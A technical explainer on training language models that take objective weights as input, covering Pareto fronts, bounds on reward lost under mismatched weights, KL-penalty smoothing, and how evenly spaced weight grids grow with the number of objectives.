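# Covering high-dimensional preference weights when training preference-conditioned language models

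## Language models that take a weighting of objectives as input

A preference-conditioned language model takes two inputs, the user's prompt and a list of numbers that set how much each of several objectives should count in the answer. For example, a list might give safety much more weight than detail. The user or developer can change the list without retraining the model. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from several reward signals instead of one.

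Developers commonly finish training a chat assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores higher. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Model for All* that this method commits the assistant to a single average preference, which the developer chooses.

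An alternative is to keep a separate reward model for each objective, such as one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) took pairs of answers from a model not optimised for either objective and found that the two reward models ranked about 26% of the pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The answer that scores higher on one objective therefore usually scores lower on the other, and someone has to decide how much of each to give up.

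Two or three broad objectives still describe only coarsely what developers ask of an assistant. Anthropic, for example, publishes a constitution, a long document of principles for the behaviour of its Claude models. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned it into 329 separately scored criteria in 50 subsections, including criteria on overstating certainty, facilitating harmful acts and giving excessively harsh feedback. In the experiments, a language model scored each answer on 89 of these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Models retrained with a higher weight on fulfilling requests were more helpful but also more harmful.

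Weighted checklists are now common. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the standard choice as scoring each criterion separately and then taking a normalised weighted sum. It also warns of compensation, where an answer that fails a critical criterion can make up the lost reward on easier ones. *QA-LIGN* (2025) limits compensation by capping the total reward at the harmlessness score.

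Gaebler and colleagues train a new model for each new set of weights, so the finished model never receives the weights as input. They note that earlier work on steering several objectives demonstrates control over only a few broad ones. A preference-conditioned model for their reward would have to accept any set of 89 weights as input.

### Weight vectors and trade-offs

Let m be the number of objectives, and let rᵢ(x, y) be the score that the i-th reward function gives to answer y on prompt x. A weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₘ) is a list of m non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Linear scalarization turns the m scores into one by taking their weighted sum:

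R(x, y, w) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₘrₘ(x, y)

Checklists often give a negative weight to a behaviour the assistant should avoid. Such a checklist can be put in the same form by making that weight positive, reversing the sign of the behaviour's score, and dividing all the weights by their total. These steps do not change which of two answers scores higher.

The preference simplex is the set of all weight vectors for m objectives. It has m − 1 dimensions because the last weight follows from the others, so it is a line segment for two objectives, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. A vertex puts all the weight on one objective, a face contains the vectors that put weight on only some of the objectives, and the centre weights all of them equally.

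Lee and colleagues test their two-objective models on eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, in steps of ten from 0% harmlessness and 100% helpfulness (0/100) to the reverse (100/0). One of their prompts asks which animals a person can hunt for fun. At 0/100, the model listed deer, ducks, turkeys and larger game such as elk and bear. At 50/50, it gave a similar list and added a reminder to check local laws and hold the proper licences. At 100/0, it declined to answer.

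Suppose only three assistants are possible: a frank one, a cautious one and one that refuses readily. The table below uses invented average scores for each to illustrate how the choice of weights determines which behaviour is selected. The last five columns give the weighted sum at five of the eleven weightings.

| Assistant | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 0/100 | 30/70 | 50/50 | 70/30 | 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
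| Frank | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The frank assistant is best for weightings from 0/100 to 30/70, the cautious one from 40/60 to 60/40, and the refusing one from 70/30 upwards. All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of achievable reward combinations in which no objective can rise without another falling. A fourth assistant with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 would not be on the front, because the cautious assistant scores higher on both objectives.

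Researchers often compare fronts by their hypervolume. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the volume of reward space that a set of solutions dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, the volume is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), each assistant dominates the rectangle between that point and its pair of scores, and the three rectangles together cover an area of 0.49. Without the cautious assistant, the area drops to 0.25. These figures depend on the reference point, so two hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same one.

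Lu and colleagues explain that linear scalarization recovers the parts of a Pareto front that bulge outwards but misses the non-convex parts, where the front bends inwards. For example, if the cautious assistant scored 0.6 and 0.4, it would still be on the front, but no weighting would select it.

### One model instead of many

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are the possible next pieces of text. The most direct way to cover eleven weightings is to train eleven policies, each on a different fixed weighted sum of the objectives. He and colleagues compare how many models different methods train. The direct approach trains one per weighting, methods that blend specialised models afterwards train one per objective, and methods that write the weights or target rewards into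 the prompt train only one.

Lee and colleagues measured the computing time saved when training LLaMA-2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, for harmlessness and helpfulness. Eleven separate runs took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, an average of 9.27 hours each, while their single preference-conditioned policy took 8.95. They report that its front matched or exceeded that of the separate models. This comparison relies on plotted fronts for their own method, and the tables that average results over five repetitions omit the separate models.

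A conditioned policy divides its training among all the weightings, in a run about as long as a separate model gets for just one. This can work because, as De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, the best policies for two similar weightings often share structure, so training them separately means learning much the same thing twice. However, Lee and colleagues mention C-MORL, a method from outside language modelling, whose designers train a population of policies on the grounds that conditioning scales poorly as the number of objectives grows.

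Training a preference-conditioned policy usually repeats five steps.

1. Draw a weight vector w from some distribution over the simplex, and pick a prompt. In general practice, according to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, each episode gets a fresh draw; for a language model an episode is one answer.
2. Give the model the prompt together with w, and let it generate an answer. Lee and colleagues state the weights in words, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and add a short description of each objective.
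3. Score the answer with every reward function, which yields m numbers.
4. Take the weighted sum of those numbers, using the same w that the model received.
5. Update the model's parameters so that answers with a high weighted sum become more likely for that prompt and that w. A penalty normally keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

Suppose that a model refuses a request, and the refusal scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. The refusal earns a reward of 0.74 if the weighting is 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, but 0.26 if those weights are swapped. A model whose answers do not vary with the weights therefore misses reward that a responsive model can earn, so training pushes models to adapt their answers to the weights.

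Methods differ mainly in where w comes from and how it enters the model. He and colleagues draw w from a finite list and add a second training term that pulls the average rewards towards the values in w. Lee and colleagues shift the distribution during training towards the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. *Meta-Aligner* (2026), by Xu, Liu and colleagues, replaces the random draw with a small network that computes the weights from the prompt.

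In all these versions, each update is based on the rewards at the weight vectors in the current batch, but it changes parameters that the model uses at every weight vector. The model's behavior at a weighting that was not used in training therefore results from what it learned from the weightings that were.

### Three meanings of coverage

Researchers use "covering the simplex" to mean at least three different things, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of coverage for evidence of another.

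The geometric sense concerns only weight vectors. The L1 distance between two weight vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which ranges from 0 to 2 on the simplex. A cover of radius ε is a finite set of weight vectors such that every weight vector lies within L1 distance ε of one of them. The eleven weightings form a cover of radius 0.1 because the vectors farthest from the set, such as 35/65, differ from their nearest neighbour by 0.05 in each entry. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) builds a grid of nearby points as the first stage of PALM, an algorithm that selects a small portfolio of language models. One can check a geometric cover by hand before training any model.

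Coverage by policies concerns reward. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a convex coverage set as a set of policies that contains a best one for every weight vector. Kim and colleagues relax "best" to "nearly best". Write J(π, w) for the average weighted reward of policy π, less any penalty for drift, and opt(w) for the highest value that any available policy can reach. A portfolio then covers the simplex if for every w it contains some π with

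J(π, w) ≥ (1 − a) · opt(w) − b

where a is a proportional allowance and b a fixed one. The three assistants in the table satisfy this with both allowances at zero, so three policies serve all eleven weightings and everything between them. The cautious assistant alone would do if one accepted b = 0.3, its shortfall at 100/0.

A single conditioned policy must meet a stricter requirement, which is to come close to opt(w) when given w itself. Behaving well under another weighting does not help. Lee and colleagues assume in their theory that one model lies within a fixed margin of the optimum at every weight vector. They suggest estimating the margin by comparing the model with separately trained ones on a grid, and acknowledge that the largest gap on the grid is only a lower bound. For example, a test at eleven weightings cannot rule out a wider gap at an untested one such as 35/65.

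The remaining sense concerns the training distribution. A distribution has full support if it gives positive probability to every open region of the simplex. Training that draws from it will eventually visit each region, but the visits may be rare, or may not happen at all in a run of practical length. Even regular visits may not be enough, because the usual objective is the average reward over all draws. Suppose 10% of draws fall in a region where the objectives are hard to reconcile. Compared with an even-handed policy, another policy scores 0.1 less in this region and 0.1 more on the other 90% of draws. Its average is 0.08 higher, so training favours it, although it is worse where performance was already weak. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for any hard region that receives less than half of the draws.

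A geometric cover of the weight space can give every weight vector a near-optimal model nearby if a separate model is trained to optimality at each point of the cover and small errors in the weights reduce reward only slightly. This argument does not carry over to a single policy conditioned on the weights. Training on a weight vector a few times during a shared run does not make the policy optimal there, and the training loop never tests the policy's answers at the vectors in between.

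The number of weightings that training must cover grows quickly with the number of objectives. A grid with steps of ten percentage points has 11 weightings for two objectives and 66 for three. Lee and colleagues evaluate their three-objective policy at 13 weightings. Gaebler and colleagues use 89 criteria, so their possible weightings form an 88-dimensional simplex.

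## How much reward is lost when the weights are slightly off

Suppose a user asks for 35% harmlessness and 65% helpfulness, but the nearest model the developer trained was for 40/60. The user loses some weighted reward, and the distance between the two weightings limits the loss.

### The transfer bound

Assume that every reward function gives scores between 0 and 1. Let s(π) be the list of m average scores that a policy π earns. Its weighted reward at w is then J(π, w) = w·s(π), where the dot stands for the weighted sum. Let π_w be the best policy at w and π_v the best at v. The loss from using π_w at v is

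opt(v) − J(π_w, v) = (v − w)·(s(π_v) − s(π_w)) − (J(π_w, w) − J(π_v, w))

The last bracket is never negative, because π_w is the best policy at w, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger. In what remains, no average score can differ between the two policies by more than 1. Hence

opt(v) − J(π_w, v) ≤ |v₁ − w₁| + … + |v_m − w_m|

The loss is at most the L1 distance between the two weight vectors, a limit called the transfer bound. If the rewards span a range of B instead of 1, the bound is B times as large.

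Among the three invented assistants of the previous section, the frank one is best at 30/70. At 40/60 it scores 0.62 and the cautious one scores 0.66, so keeping the frank assistant loses 0.04 of reward. The bound on this loss is 0.2, which is loose here because the two assistants' scores differ by only 0.4 on one objective and 0.2 on the other, and because the frank one had a small lead at 30/70.

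The bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For example, two policies with average scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) both earn 0.5 at weights of 50/50, so either counts as optimal there. At 40/60, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6. Using the first therefore loses 0.2, which equals the L1 distance between the two weight vectors.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model cancels out of the calculation, provided it depends on the policy but not on the weights. If π_w falls short of the best reward at w by η, the loss at v is at most η plus the L1 distance between w and v. So if eleven models are each optimal at one of the eleven two-objective weightings, the nearest one loses at most 0.1 at any weighting in between.

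With many objectives, small changes to individual weights can add up to a much larger L1 distance. If 89 criteria have equal weights, each weight is about 0.011. Raising 44 of them by 0.002 and lowering another 44 by the same amount changes no weight by more than a fifth, but the L1 distance is 0.176. The bound is uninformative beyond a distance of 1, because no weighted reward can exceed 1.

### Proportional and fixed errors

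Kim and colleagues prove a version that compares the vectors one weight at a time. It applies when every objective satisfies

|wᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε′vᵢ + δ′

where ε′ allows an error in proportion to the weight and δ′ allows a fixed one. The policy that is optimal at w then satisfies

J(π_w, v) ≥ (1 − 2ε′)·opt(v) − 2(δ′R_max + ε′f_max)

R_max is the largest total of average scores, in absolute value, that any policy earns across all objectives, and f_max is the largest drift penalty. The proof first shows that switching from w to v changes any policy's value by at most ξ = ε′(opt(v) + f_max) + δ′R_max. The best policy at v therefore earns at least opt(v) − ξ at w, and π_w earns at least as much there. Evaluating π_w at v instead lowers its value by at most another ξ, so the total loss is at most 2ξ.

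For example, let w give each of 20 objectives a weight of 0.05, and let v give ten of them 0.055 and the other ten 0.045. The L1 distance is 0.1, so the transfer bound allows a loss of up to 0.1. Ignoring the penalty, suppose the objectives conflict so much that the best policy averages only 0.3 on each. Then opt(v) is 0.3 and R_max is 6. The version by Kim and colleagues gives a maximum loss of 0.067 if the whole error is treated as proportional (ε′ = 1/9), or 0.06 if it is treated as fixed (δ′ = 0.005). If the best policy instead averages 0.8 on each objective, these figures rise to 0.178 and 0.16, and the transfer bound is tighter. Kim and colleagues' version is therefore most useful when no policy can score well on most objectives at once.

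The inequality also requires non-negative average scores, because the first step of the proof replaces the weighted sum of the scores' absolute values with the weighted sum of the scores themselves. For example, if two policies have scores (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the one that is optimal at 55/45 earns −0.1 at 45/55, whereas the inequality with ε′ = 2/9 would give a lower bound of 0.056. Reward models do produce negative scores. The summarisation models that Lee and colleagues tested all had a negative weighted reward at their worst weighting. Adding the same constant to every reward function avoids the problem without changing which policy is best, but it raises R_max.

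### The best value is continuous, but the best policy can jump

For a fixed policy, the weighted reward is linear in the weights. The highest achievable reward, opt(w), is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes opt(w) as piecewise linear and convex, and *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties and infers that it is continuous. Convexity means that the value at a weighting between two others never exceeds the corresponding average of their values. A drift penalty only shifts each policy's function down, so opt(w) stays convex.

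Convexity gives an upper bound on the reward at weightings the developer hasn't trained for. Suppose the developer has trained models only at 30/70, which produced the frank assistant with a reward of 0.69, and at 70/30, which produced the refusing one with a reward of 0.66. At 50/50, no policy can earn more than the average of the two, 0.675. The frank assistant earns 0.55 there, so it loses at most 0.125, whereas the transfer bound would allow a loss of 0.4. The true loss is 0.10, because the cautious assistant would earn 0.65. Kim and colleagues use such upper bounds on reward in their portfolio algorithm to avoid training unnecessary models.

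The transfer bound limits the loss of reward but not the change in behaviour, because the policy that achieves opt(w) can change abruptly even though opt(w) does not. With the two policies that score (1, 0) and (0, 1), opt(w) is the larger of the two weights. It falls steadily from 1 at 0/100 to 0.5 at 50/50 and then rises again. The best policy is (0, 1) at 49/51 and (1, 0) at 51/49. A user who asks for 49/51 and gets the model for 51/49 loses only 0.02 in weighted reward but receives the opposite behaviour.

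At exactly 50/50, both policies and every random mixture of them are optimal. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that such ties make the training target ambiguous and can cause the solution to switch as the weights change. Two training runs at 50/50 could learn opposite behaviours that earn the same reward.

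Distant weightings can also produce the same behaviour. In a safety task with two objectives, Kim and colleagues compared answers to a single prompt about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The answers at 50/50 and 0/100 were nearly identical, although the L1 distance between these weightings is 1.

A network whose behaviour changes gradually with the weights cannot reproduce a jump exactly, but it loses little reward by smoothing the jump over. Suppose the probability that the network behaves like the policy with scores (1, 0) rises linearly from 0 at weights of 45/55 to 1 at 55/45. The network then loses at most 0.0125, because it mixes the two behaviours only where they earn nearly the same reward.

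### How a KL penalty smooths the jump

Most training runs already include a term that smooths the jump. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average weighted reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the optimum for a prompt x, which Lee and colleagues call the tilted distribution, is

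π_w(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(w·r(x, y)/β) / Z_w(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's weighted reward, and Z_w(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Each w has exactly one optimum, so no ties remain.

To see how fast this optimum moves, take natural logarithms at two weightings and subtract:

log π_v(y | x) − log π_w(y | x) = (v − w)·r(x, y)/β − (log Z_v(x) − log Z_w(x))

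Both weight vectors sum to 1, so moving from w to v shifts weight from some objectives to others, and the total shifted is half the L1 distance between w and v. With scores between 0 and 1, the weighted reward of any answer therefore changes by at most half the L1 distance, and (v − w)·r(x, y)/β is at most that amount divided by β in absolute value. The change in log Z has the same limit, because Z averages the same exponentials over the reference policy's answers. Together, these changes shift the log-probability of any answer by at most the L1 distance divided by β. With β = 0.2 and a distance of 0.1, no answer's probability rises or falls by more than a factor of about 1.65.

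Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows the optimal probability of the answer that scores (1, 0).

| Weighting | No penalty | β = 0.01 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 | 0% | under 0.1% | 26.9% |
| 49/51 | 0% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| 50/50 | any value | 50% | 50% |
| 51/49 | 100% | 88.1% | 52.5% |
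| 60/40 | 100% | over 99.9% | 73.1% |

The smoothness lowers the average reward. At 60/40 with β = 0.2, the average weighted reward is 0.546, while always giving the better answer would earn 0.6. With β = 0.01, the model loses almost no reward at 60/40, but most of the jump returns.

Related results exist for more general settings. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The bonus breaks ties, so there is only one optimal policy, and it changes at most in proportion to the change in reward. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) obtain the same kind of continuity in the weights for problems with two objectives and a KL penalty.

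Equal steps in the weights can give very unequal steps in reward, even though the reward changes continuously. For a choice among a fixed set of answers, Jiang and colleagues show that the optimum moves along the Pareto front at a speed proportional to 1/β and to the variance, under the current policy, of the difference between the two rewards. The optimum therefore moves fast where the model spreads its probability over answers that serve different objectives, and barely moves once nearly all the probability is on one answer. They also fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise Reddit posts, with one training run per weighting and β = 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models on the front was about 5.9 times the smallest.

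Kubo and colleagues penalise each update for moving away from the previous policy instead of from a fixed reference, and replace the weighted sum with a curved formula. They prove that the policy stays continuous in the weights after any finite number of updates, but only for small problems in which a table stores the policy. They offer no theory for neural networks, and the continuity may weaken in practice as training goes on. With an ordinary weighted sum and a single prompt, successive updates multiply their exponential factors, so 20 updates at β = 0.2 give the same policy as one update at β = 0.01.

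The limit on log-probabilities also assumes that the reference policy is the same at both weightings, which is not quite true of models that read the weights in the prompt. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the reference policy sees the same sentence about percentages as the trained model, so its answers may change with the weights. Any such change adds to the shift, and the formula does not limit it. It can also break the transfer bound, because the penalty then depends on the weights.

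### What a single network still has to achieve

The transfer bound applies to separately optimised policies, so a single preference-conditioned network needs an extra term. Let w be a weighting at which the network, when given w, falls short of the best reward by η. Its loss at a nearby v, when given v, is at most

η + (L1 distance between v and w) + κ

where κ is the weighted reward at v that the network loses because its input is v and not w. A developer can measure η at chosen weightings and calculate the distance, but κ depends on how the network behaves between the weightings on which it was trained. Kubo and colleagues note that earlier methods with a single network typically assume such regularity without verifying it.

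A developer can remove κ by rounding each requested weighting to the nearest tested one before passing it to the network. The guarantee is then η plus the L1 distance, as it is for separate models, but the system can offer only the tested weightings.

To guarantee good behaviour at every weighting without rounding, one needs the fixed margin that Lee and colleagues assume in their theory. They call this assumption simultaneous ε-realizability, where ε is the margin. One setting of the network's parameters must satisfy, for every weight vector w,

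J(π given w, w) ≥ opt(w) − ε

where J is now the weighted reward without the penalty, and opt(w) is the highest value that the same network could reach if all its parameters served w alone. They prove that such a model also comes within ε of the best possible worst-case reward, whichever set of distributions over weightings the worst case is taken from. If the assumption fails, some weightings must lose more than ε whatever the training does, and the distribution of training weights influences which ones. Choosing that distribution adversarially, as Lee and colleagues do, can share out the loss but cannot make the network more capable.

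The assumption is only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. It can also be strict. According to Lee and colleagues, the main theorem behind Panacea, an earlier single-model method, assumes ε = 0. They divide ε into two parts. The first is the reward lost to the KL penalty, which is at most 0.056 in the example with two answers and β = 0.2. The second is the reward lost because all weightings share one model, the network has limited capacity, and training is imperfect. Only the KL part has a formula, and a lower β reduces it.

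Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the conditioned model with models trained separately on a grid of weights. This test treats the separate models as optimal, which in practice they are not. Where the conditioned model beats them, either their training stopped short of the true optimum or their penalty limited the reward they reached. A small gap may therefore mean only that both approaches fall equally short of the optimum. Kim and colleagues face the same difficulty, and define opt(w) as what the available fine-tuning procedure can achieve.

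The strength of the penalty, β, also complicates the comparison. Lee and colleagues consider a conditioned model that ignores its weights. Each of m objectives has an average weight of 1/m, so each reward counts only 1/m as much as it does for a specialist trained on that objective alone, while the penalty is just as strong. To match the specialist, β has to be divided by m. Their fronts improved when they did this with two and three objectives, although the same runs also loosened another limit on drift. The rule is exact only for a model that ignores its weights, but if it held roughly for 89 criteria, a β copied from single-objective training would be far too large.

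Because the optimal reward is convex in the weights, the test also works at weightings where no separate model was trained. If the optimal rewards at 30/70 and 40/60 are 0.69 and 0.66, no policy can earn more than their average, 0.675, at 35/65. A conditioned model that earns 0.65 there is within 0.025 of the best, and checking this requires only sampling from the model and scoring its outputs. In principle, m specialists, one at each vertex, give an upper bound for the entire simplex. The bound is loose where objectives conflict. For the three assistants, it is 0.9 at every weighting, while the best reward at 50/50 is 0.65. To tighten it, a developer has to train more separate models at weightings inside the simplex.

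## Evenly spaced grids of weights and how fast they grow

A developer who trains or tests a model at several weightings has to choose which ones. The usual choice in multi-objective optimisation is an evenly spaced grid, in which every weight is a multiple of 1/H, where the whole number H is the number of divisions. Das and Dennis introduced this grid in *Normal-Boundary Intersection* (1998), a paper on tracing Pareto fronts, and researchers now call it the Das–Dennis grid. With two objectives, H = 10 gives the eleven weightings from 0/100 to 100/0.

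### Building and counting the grid

*A Multi- or Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm with Global Loop Update* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes how to build the grid one weight at a time. The first weight can be any multiple of 1/H from 0 to 1. Each later weight can be any multiple of 1/H that does not exceed what the earlier weights left over, except the last, which takes whatever remains.

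With three objectives and two divisions, this gives six weight vectors: (0, 0, 1), (0, ½, ½), (0, 1, 0), (½, 0, ½), (½, ½, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, obtain the same six differently. They try all nine combinations of values for the first two weights, compute the third, and discard the three combinations that make it negative. With 20 objectives and H = 10, their procedure would try about 6 × 10¹⁹ combinations to find 20 million valid ones, so the order in which a program builds the grid matters.

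To count the grid, think of the total weight as H equal units laid out in a row. Placing m − 1 dividers among them splits the row into m groups, one for each objective, and the size of a group is that objective's weight in units of 1/H. For example, the row "unit, divider, divider, unit" stands for (½, 0, ½). Units and dividers together occupy H + m − 1 positions, and choosing which positions hold the dividers fixes the weight vector. The number of grid points is therefore

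C(H + m − 1, m − 1) = (H + m − 1)! / (H! (m − 1)!)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. With ten divisions, the grid has the following sizes.

| Objectives (m) | Weightings at H = 10 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 20 | 20,030,010 |

For the 89 criteria that Gaebler and colleagues used, the number is about 1.4 × 10¹³.

If the number of objectives m is fixed, the number of weightings in the grid is a polynomial of degree m − 1 in H. Doubling H from 10 to 20 multiplies the grid by 3.5 with three objectives, by about 11 with five, and by about 3,400 with twenty. If H is fixed, the number of weightings is a polynomial of degree H in m, so going from 10 to 20 objectives at H = 10 multiplies the grid by 217. The growth is exponential when m and H rise in proportion. If H always equals m, each extra objective multiplies the grid by almost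 four, and 20 objectives need about 69 billion weightings.

The polynomial growth at fixed H may look manageable, but the grid also gets worse at its job as m rises.

### How far a weight vector can be from the grid

Reznik (2010), in *Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions*, studied the same grid for compressing lists of probabilities, which are also non-negative and sum to 1. He gives a fast way to find the grid point nearest to a vector v. His method multiplies every entry by H and rounds it to the nearest whole number. If the total is above H, the method lowers the entries that rounding raised the most, and if the total is below H, it raises those that rounding lowered the most.

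An equivalent procedure makes the error easier to calculate. It first rounds every entry of Hv down, leaving remainders between 0 and 1. These remainders add up to a whole number k, because the entries of Hv sum to H and the rounded entries are whole. The procedure then adds 1 to each of the k rounded entries with the largest remainders. If those k remainders sum to S, the raised entries exceed their original values in Hv by a total of k − S, and the other entries fall short by the same total. The L1 distance from v to the grid point is therefore 2(k − S)/H.

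The k largest remainders must be at least as large as the average remainder, k/m, so S is at least k²/m. The distance is therefore at most 2k(m − k)/(mH), which is greatest when k is as close as possible to m/2. Writing r for m/2 rounded down, the worst distance is

2r(m − r) / (mH)

A weight vector is at this maximum distance from the grid when all its remainders equal r/m. These remainders use up r of the H units, so such a vector exists only if H is at least r. When H is less than r, the centre of the simplex is farthest from the grid, at a distance of 2(1 − H/m). Reznik gives the formula for the maximum without requiring H to be at least r. For 89 objectives and ten divisions, that formula gives 4.45, which is impossible because no two weight vectors are more than 2 apart, and the correct distance is 1.78.

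With three objectives and H = 10, the centre is also one of the vectors farthest from the grid. Each of its weights is a third, and the nearest grid points are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and its rearrangements, at an L1 distance of 0.13. With twenty objectives, equal weighting gives each one 0.05, exactly halfway between the grid values 0 and 0.1. The nearest grid points give 0.1 to ten objectives and nothing to the other ten, so a user who asked for all twenty principles to count equally would get a model trained to ignore half of them. The twenty errors of 0.05 add up to an L1 distance of 1.0, at which the transfer bound no longer limits the loss of reward.

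*On the separation of correlation-assisted sum capacities of multiple access channels* (2022), a paper on communication theory, uses an easier proof to bound the distance by 2(m − 1)/H, which is nearly four times the exact value when m is large. A developer who relied on this bound to guarantee a distance of at most 0.2 with twenty objectives would choose H = 190, when H = 50 is enough.

### The size of a cover with a fixed radius

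A fair comparison between different numbers of objectives holds the radius fixed and lets H rise. For even m, the worst distance is m/(2H), so H must grow in proportion to m, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with m. The table shows the grid needed for a radius of 0.2, at which separately optimised models lose at most 0.2 of weighted reward. The last column gives a lower bound on the size of any cover of that radius, evenly spaced or not.

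| Objectives | Worst distance at H = 10 | H for radius 0.2 | Weightings in that grid | Minimum for any cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 7 | 36 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 12 | 1,820 | 143 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 25 | 52,451,256 | 20,568 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 50 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ | about 2.8 × 10⁸ |
| 89 | 1.78 | 223 | about 10⁷⁹ | about 2 × 10³⁶ |

The minimum comes from comparing volumes. Each chosen point covers a small region containing the weight vectors within distance ε of it, and these regions can cover the simplex only if their total volume is at least that of the simplex.

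To find the volume of one region, consider how a vector in it can differ from the point in the middle. Some p of the entries are higher, by a total of s, and the other m − p are lower by the same total. Since the L1 distance is 2s, s can be at most ε/2. For a given s, the increases form a simplex of p − 1 dimensions and the decreases form one of m − p − 1 dimensions. Multiplying their volumes and integrating over s from 0 to ε/2 gives, for one choice of the p entries, a volume of

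(ε/2)^(m−1) · C(m − 2, p − 1)

times that of the whole simplex. There are C(m, p) ways to choose which entries rise. The sum of C(m, p) · C(m − 2, p − 1) over all p from 1 to m − 1 is C(2m − 2, m − 1), by a standard identity for binomial coefficients. So the number of points in any cover of radius ε is at least

(2/ε)^(m−1) / C(2m − 2, m − 1)

With 20 objectives and ε = 0.2, this minimum is 10¹⁹ divided by about 3.5 × 10¹⁰, or roughly 280 million points. The grid uses over a hundred million times as many, so a better arrangement might need far fewer points, but it would still need too many for a developer to train a separate model for each. Between 10 and 20 objectives, each extra objective multiplies the number of grid points by about 7.8 and the minimum by about 2.6.

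The same formula applies to the weightings at which researchers test a model. Lee and colleagues evaluate three objectives at 13 weightings. Covering the triangle of possible weightings with radius 0.2 takes at least 17 points, so wherever the 13 are placed, some weighting lies more than 0.2 from all of them.

The true minimum is usually higher than the formula gives, because the regions have to overlap and those near the edge extend outside the simplex. For coarse covers, where ε exceeds 0.5, the formula stops growing with m, but a cover may still need more than a few points.

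The grid is inefficient partly because it places points exactly on the edges of the simplex, which Reznik notes is a poor choice when H is small. He suggests moving the points inwards by replacing each weight k/H with (k + β)/(H + βm), and finds that β = 1/m seems to work best. With two objectives and H = 4, this gives first weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These five weightings form a cover of radius 0.2, while the ordinary grid needs six for the same radius.

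A finer cover needs many more points, even if they are placed as well as possible. Reznik shows that, once the number of points is large, the grid's radius shrinks at the same rate as that of the best possible cover. With m objectives, halving the radius then takes about 2^(m−1) times as many points, or 524,288 times as many for twenty objectives.

### Measuring distance by L2

The gaps look smaller under L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences). With twenty objectives and H = 10, the centre is 1.0 from the nearest grid point in L1 distance but only 0.22 in L2, because squaring makes many small differences count for little.

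By the approximate Carathéodory theorem, an average of a few vertices comes close to any point of the simplex. The number of vertices required does not depend on the dimension.

Every weight vector v lies within L2 distance 1/√H of some point on the Das–Dennis grid. To prove this, suppose we draw an objective at random H times, using the weights in v as probabilities, and give an objective 1/H of the weight each time it is drawn. The result is a grid point whose i-th entry has mean vᵢ and variance vᵢ(1 − vᵢ)/H. Its average squared distance from v is the sum of these variances, which is less than 1/H. At least one possible outcome has a squared distance no larger than this average, so that grid point is within 1/√H of v.

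With H = 25, the L2 distance is thus at most 0.2 for any number of objectives. This bound holds even for a vector that weights all 89 objectives, although the nearest grid point can give nonzero weight to at most 25 of them. Since H no longer has to rise with m, the number of grid points grows polynomially in m. For 89 criteria, the grid has about 8 × 10²⁴ weightings, which is far fewer than 10⁷⁹ but still far too many to train on.

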